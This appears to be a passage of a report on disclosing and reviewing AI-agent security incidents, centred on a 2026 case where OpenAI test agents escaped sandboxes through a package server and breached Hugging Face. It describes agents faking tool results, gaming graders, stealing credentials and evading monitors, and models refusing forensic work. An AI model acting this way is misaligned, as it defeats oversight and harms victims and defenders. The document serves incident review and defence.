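The best reason to delay publishing details of a breach is an unpatched flaw, because criminals can use the description until the flaw is fixed. Security researchers therefore usually tell the owner privately and agree on a publication date. The released messages show that staff in Canberra worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. An unpatched flaw is also a reason to tell the victim sooner. The flaw in the Medicare portal was open for at least 83 days without its owner knowing, and any other attacker could have found it in that time.

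Legal 500 notes that an incident of this kind may make the developer liable as well as the organisation that lost the data. A non-profit group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, wants policymakers to consider enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before they write new ones. The European Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice.

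A company can reduce the legal risk of disclosure by keeping a factual timeline for victims and authorities separate from a legal analysis that its lawyers control. Not disclosing also carries legal risk, especially once a deadline has passed.

First accounts are also often incomplete. In July, Anthropic attributed its models' attacks on real companies to test machines left online by mistake, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Anthropic's later review also found that the models had been reckless and had read evidence selectively to justify what they were doing. Australia's deputy prime minister first said that the agent's contact with three other government sites appeared entirely normal, but according to the later timeline, it tried and failed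 to get non-public data from one of them.

The Forum's slides also warn against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them. The concern is still reasonable if the first report must name a cause, but it is much weaker if that report can be three sentences long, as a NIS2 early warning more or less can.

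In September 2026, CISA, the FBI and agencies from four allied countries published advice for service providers on crisis communication. According to ClearanceJobs, they tell companies to state what they know, what they don't know and what they are still investigating, and to update this often. In July, Anthropic could have written: "Our models entered three companies' systems. The test machines were online by mistake. We don't yet know whether that fully explains it." Other developers could have checked their test machines that day, and Anthropic would have been able to add later findings without revising its account.

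A developer should tell victims as soon as it has good reason to suspect a break-in, and authorities by the earliest deadline that might apply. The public announcement can wait until the victim has closed the flaw, but the developer and victim should agree on a latest date, perhaps two weeks after the victim is notified. Australia's announcement came 14 days after OpenAI's email, even though the email went to an unread inbox. If the flaw is still open on the agreed date, the developer can disclose the incident without saying how the agent got in.

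## Reviewing an incident afterwards: OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026

After containing an incident and warning the people affected, an operator still has to work out why its safeguards failed. The July 2026 incident is useful for practising this because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside team have all published accounts of it, and the accounts differ on some points.

### How to run a review

1. **Build one timeline.** List every event in one time zone, with the log it came from. Prefer logs the agent couldn't edit. If two accounts disagree, keep both until somebody finds out which is right.
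2. **Mark the decisions.** Find each point where a person knew something was wrong and chose what to do, even if they chose to do nothing. Write down what they knew then, because hindsight makes every warning look obvious.
3. **Name the control that should have acted.** "Human error" isn't an answer, since the next tired person will make the same error.
4. **Give each fix an owner, a date and a test.** Nobody can finish "improve monitoring". The network team can finish "show by 1 September that a test program can't reach the internet through the package server".
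5. **Have outsiders check the result.** They need the raw logs and the freedom to choose their own questions.

The first step is harder when agents have written some of the evidence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts from the July incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In at least 96 of them, about 7 percent, the agents had faked tool results. The fakes they found were small tests aimed at an automated grader, but a reviewer with only the transcripts could have copied them into the timeline as facts.

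Few incidents will get as much attention as this one. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents defied their users' wishes, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track all such cases and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading or reviewing the work.

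### Signals and decisions

The agents got out of their sandboxes through the package server, which had wider access. The table lists events from OpenAI's technical report, with times in UTC.

| Time | Signal or event | Decision at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, 18:24 | Agents reach the internet through the package server. Around this time, an internal team sees agents using a message board and going online without permission | None given |
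| 27 June | A security tool flags a scan of the research network | Responders trace it to a hacking test and let the run continue |
| 5 July, 19:50 | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken administrator control of the package server | Take the server offline, save its storage and revoke credentials |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt server comes online | Close the known flaws |
| 7 July | | Resume the hacking tests |
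| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again | None |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server gives agents confidential data, including credentials | None |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face | None |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | Ask the next day, as a customer, whether it affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A security tool flags unusual identity requests linked to the package server | Investigate |
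| 19 July, 14:43 | Agents read 956 stored secrets | Still investigating |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | Begin stopping the test runs |

The accounts differ on some details. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, puts OpenAI's first message to Hugging Face on 16 July. Hugging Face's timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July because it includes the agents' preparations on other companies' services. Neither difference changes the conclusions below.

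### Where the time went

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| Rebuilt server online to internet access regained | 46 hours 50 minutes |
| Internet access regained to the first breach of Hugging Face | 3 days 4.5 hours |
| Internet access regained to the alert of 19 July | 11 days 12 hours |
| That alert to the reading of the secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| That alert to the first stops | 5 hours 34 minutes |

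The 19 July alert came about 98 percent of the way through the period between the agents' return to the internet and the first stops. The attack on Hugging Face had ended almost six days earlier, so even an instant response couldn't have protected Hugging Face. It could have protected OpenAI's own secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alarm.

The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends. OpenAI doesn't say how many people were on duty, but a reviewer should ask, because low staffing might explain part of the five and a half hours.

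### The decisions before the breach

The decision on 27 June to let the run continue is easy to condemn now. The agents were scanning OpenAI's research network, and the responders had already worked out that the agents were passing messages through the package server and using it to move through the network. In the responders' defence, agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so a scan could look like part of the exercise. Stopping the run that day would have been too late to keep the agents from becoming administrators of the server, which they had done on the evening of 26 June, but it would have come two weeks before the breach of Hugging Face.

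It is less clear what happened to the May sighting. Metz and Stone, in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, report that OpenAI knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. That knowledge apparently stayed within one team. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response were unaware of the message board and its significance when the company rebuilt the server in July. The May team and the June responders had both seen the board by then. Willison's summary of the Black Hat talk lists deleting the messages among the July repairs, so somebody involved in the clean-up probably knew about the board as well.

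On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI rightly preserved the evidence, removed the shared credential from new workloads and told the server's maker about the flaw. Three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, which may have made the repair look sound. But the rebuilt server still had a route to the internet, so the agents only needed another flaw, and they found one within a day or so of the restart.

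The rebuild also did not change what the models had learned. Some of the agents that set up a new message board on 8 July ran on a model that OpenAI had trained while the old board and its internet access were available. That model had already learned to look for a way through the server, so a clean rebuild did not protect against it.

### Would a one-hour rule have come in time?

Under OpenAI's later alert rules, a serious alert should lead to a pause within an hour unless staff can show that the alarm is false. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause by 13:03, 100 minutes before the agents read the secrets. Even if the first check had come 30 minutes late, there would have been 70 minutes to spare.

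That result holds only if the alert would have counted as serious. OpenAI wrote the rule for its monitoring of models' reasoning, but the July alert came from a conventional security tool and concerned odd identity requests. If the rule covered only the first kind of monitoring, the responders might still have investigated as they did.

On 27 June, the rule would have required a pause, because the responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On 5 July, OpenAI did take the server offline, and the trouble came from restarting it. Between 8 and 18 July, the rule would have had no effect, because OpenAI lists no alert that could have triggered the hour limit. The limit therefore helps when responders are slow to act on an alert, but not when there is no alert.

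### How Hugging Face caught it

Hugging Face found the intruder without help from OpenAI. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its detection system uses a language model to sort security alerts and revealed the compromise by connecting several of them. The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, removed the intruder, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It also tightened the rules on what its clusters may run.

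The last recorded action came after the security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. That was 46 hours after agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. The agents took less than 13 hours to go from one server to administrator access across several clusters, so Hugging Face reacted much faster than OpenAI but too slowly to stop the spread. Serious alerts at Hugging Face now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its weekend response had been weak.

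Hugging Face's defenders may not have been solely responsible for ending the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs ended together around the start of 12 July, including those of every central coordinator they had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, more than a day before the last recorded action. The researchers don't know why the runs ended.

Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion by recovering about 17,600 actions from the agents' logs on a sandbox they had used and matching them with its own platform logs, according to its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). This is the method in the first step above, because the company could check each set of records against the other. It first tried Anthropic's models for the analysis, but they refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops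 in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). It switched to GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says the analysis then took hours instead of days.

The refusals soon became an argument in a wider policy dispute over open models. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced an alliance to promote open models for defenders, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that open models might in some cases help attackers more. Hugging Face only advised defenders to have a substitute model ready. This one incident supports that advice much better than it supports either side of the dispute.

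Agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also altered a private repository, but the change never reached production. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with public models or datasets.

### The credentials that linked two investigations

After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face spent about a day investigating the same agents without knowing it. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders searched an account on an outside storage service where the agents had kept stolen files, and found Hugging Face credentials among the files. They contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled.

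Hugging Face had already replaced two of the leaked passwords because its investigators had seen the intruder take them. It had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account in its evidence. This made it very unlikely that the two investigations had come across the same passwords by chance, which the passwords alone had not ruled out. OpenAI announced the next day that it was responsible.

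Neither company could have made the link from its own records alone. If Hugging Face had been able to publish the storage account's name on 16 July, other companies could have searched their logs for it that day. Publishing such details can alert an attacker, so sharing them privately among developers would usually be safer.

### What OpenAI shut down

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 stores that the agents had used for messages. The responders also ended six workloads that the agents had started. OpenAI blocked the hacking test from running, cut most of the research environment's outside connections and later removed the package server from that environment.

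The model took longer to contain. By 23 July, staff believed they had shut down every workload using the main model and related models, and they locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found another version from the same family still running with little traffic. With an inventory of every running copy, staff would have found it on the first day.

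### Five causes and what each one requires

OpenAI's published plan describes many changes but gives no owners or completion dates. The ones in the table are suggestions.

| Cause | Control that should have acted | Requirement | Owner and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many workloads shared one credential | Separate workload identities | Every run gets its own short-lived credential, good only for installing packages | Identity team, before restart |
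| The package server had wider access than the sandboxes | Egress limits on indirect routes | No service that a sandbox can reach has its own way to the internet | Network team, before restart |
| Staff judged each alert singly | A shared incident record | A second alert about the same service reopens the first, and one person reviews both | Security lead, two weeks |
| Nobody owned odd agent behaviour | An incident plan that covers control incidents | Unauthorised contact between runs counts as an incident, with a named commander | Head of incident response, two weeks |
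| Tests resumed before OpenAI understood the cause | Restart conditions | A test program fails to get out by any route, and an executive signs the restart | Named executive, before restart |

The package server's outside access mattered most. Without it, the agents could still have exchanged messages and damaged the server, but they would have needed another way to reach Hugging Face. The shared credential mattered less. OpenAI removed it from new workloads on 6 July, but the agents were online two days later because the rebuilt server still accepted some requests without a credential.

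The third and fourth causes explain why the outside access lasted so long. A message on a package server doesn't look like a break-in to a security team, and researchers may see it as a curiosity. OpenAI now acknowledges that such behaviour doesn't always fit its incident categories, and it is adding rules on who must respond, who may stop the work and who approves a restart. Its new network design addresses the package server's wider access.

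### Why the agents kept trying

Better controls address how the agents got out, but OpenAI also investigated why they tried and found that training had sometimes rewarded such attempts. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and earned a reward. Such out-of-bounds probing became more common during one training run that contributed to the main model.

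The test made things worse because it included tasks that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks make up 22 percent of the test's 898 tasks but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A test designer could reduce the pressure on agents by removing unsolved tasks, or by letting agents report a task as impossible without losing credit.

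About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI describes it as a search for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. The agents also believed that the grader would check how they had obtained the answer, and Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool that check. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI had never switched such a check on.

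Instructions seem to matter a great deal. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold under the standard instructions and software of its public products. But a hundredfold drop from 700 would still leave seven, and a single agent found the 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others. Operators therefore need network limits as well as better instructions. Researchers also told Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

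### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. If the team had taken an hour to decide and the stop had worked, that would have been early enough to prevent the breach with most of a day to spare.

But OpenAI made the claim itself, after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues had no mandate to judge whether its safeguards worked. Replaying known bad activity also doesn't show how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same week. If there were hundreds, a responder might have dismissed the real alert.

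A page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the run. On 27 June, an alert reached people who understood much of what was happening, and they let the run continue. In September, the monitors raised the alarm but the automatic stop failed. That episode is better evidence about detection than the replay because it was a new event. It shows that detection had improved since July and that the weak point was now stopping the run.

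### The outside check and the open questions

Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files, along with the transcripts, and twice invited them back to fill gaps in the data. They took no payment but accepted computing credits worth roughly $400,000.

OpenAI also set the period the investigators could study and could remove non-public information from their text. The investigators couldn't run the main model, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They acknowledge that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

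The investigators' findings on the agents' behaviour are the strongest independent evidence about this incident. Their terms excluded OpenAI's response and planned fixes, so nobody outside the company has published a comparable review of its decisions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after an accident, with editorial independence, and for a law to require it after severe incidents if companies won't agree. That would fit this case well, because the decisions of 27 June and 7 July are the ones a company has most reason to present favourably.

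In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), Jake Williams says OpenAI knew that agents were exploiting the package server and failed to add monitoring that would catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI did restrict the rebuilt server, but it went more than eleven days without an alert on a service that agents had just taken over, which supports his point about monitoring. Whether this was negligence is harder to judge, because that depends on what the responders knew and what their rules required, and OpenAI hasn't published either.

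His colleague Jessica Hebenstreit complains that the report gives other defenders no concrete advice. The report does recommend several independent controls for each security goal and constant testing by AI attackers, but a small company would struggle to turn this advice into a work plan.

OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Several questions remain open:

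- Whom did the team that saw the agents online in May tell?
- What rule, if any, did the responders apply on 27 June?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and what tests did that person see?
- Which other services did the agents enter? In July, OpenAI counted four accounts on four services, and it still hasn't named them all.
- What exactly did the prompt tell the agents? Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report leaves it out, although the outside investigators had the question in their scope.

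Some answers may come from courts or state governments. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Investigators could learn far more about the decision to let the run continue from shift logs and messages from the last weekend of June than from a technical report.
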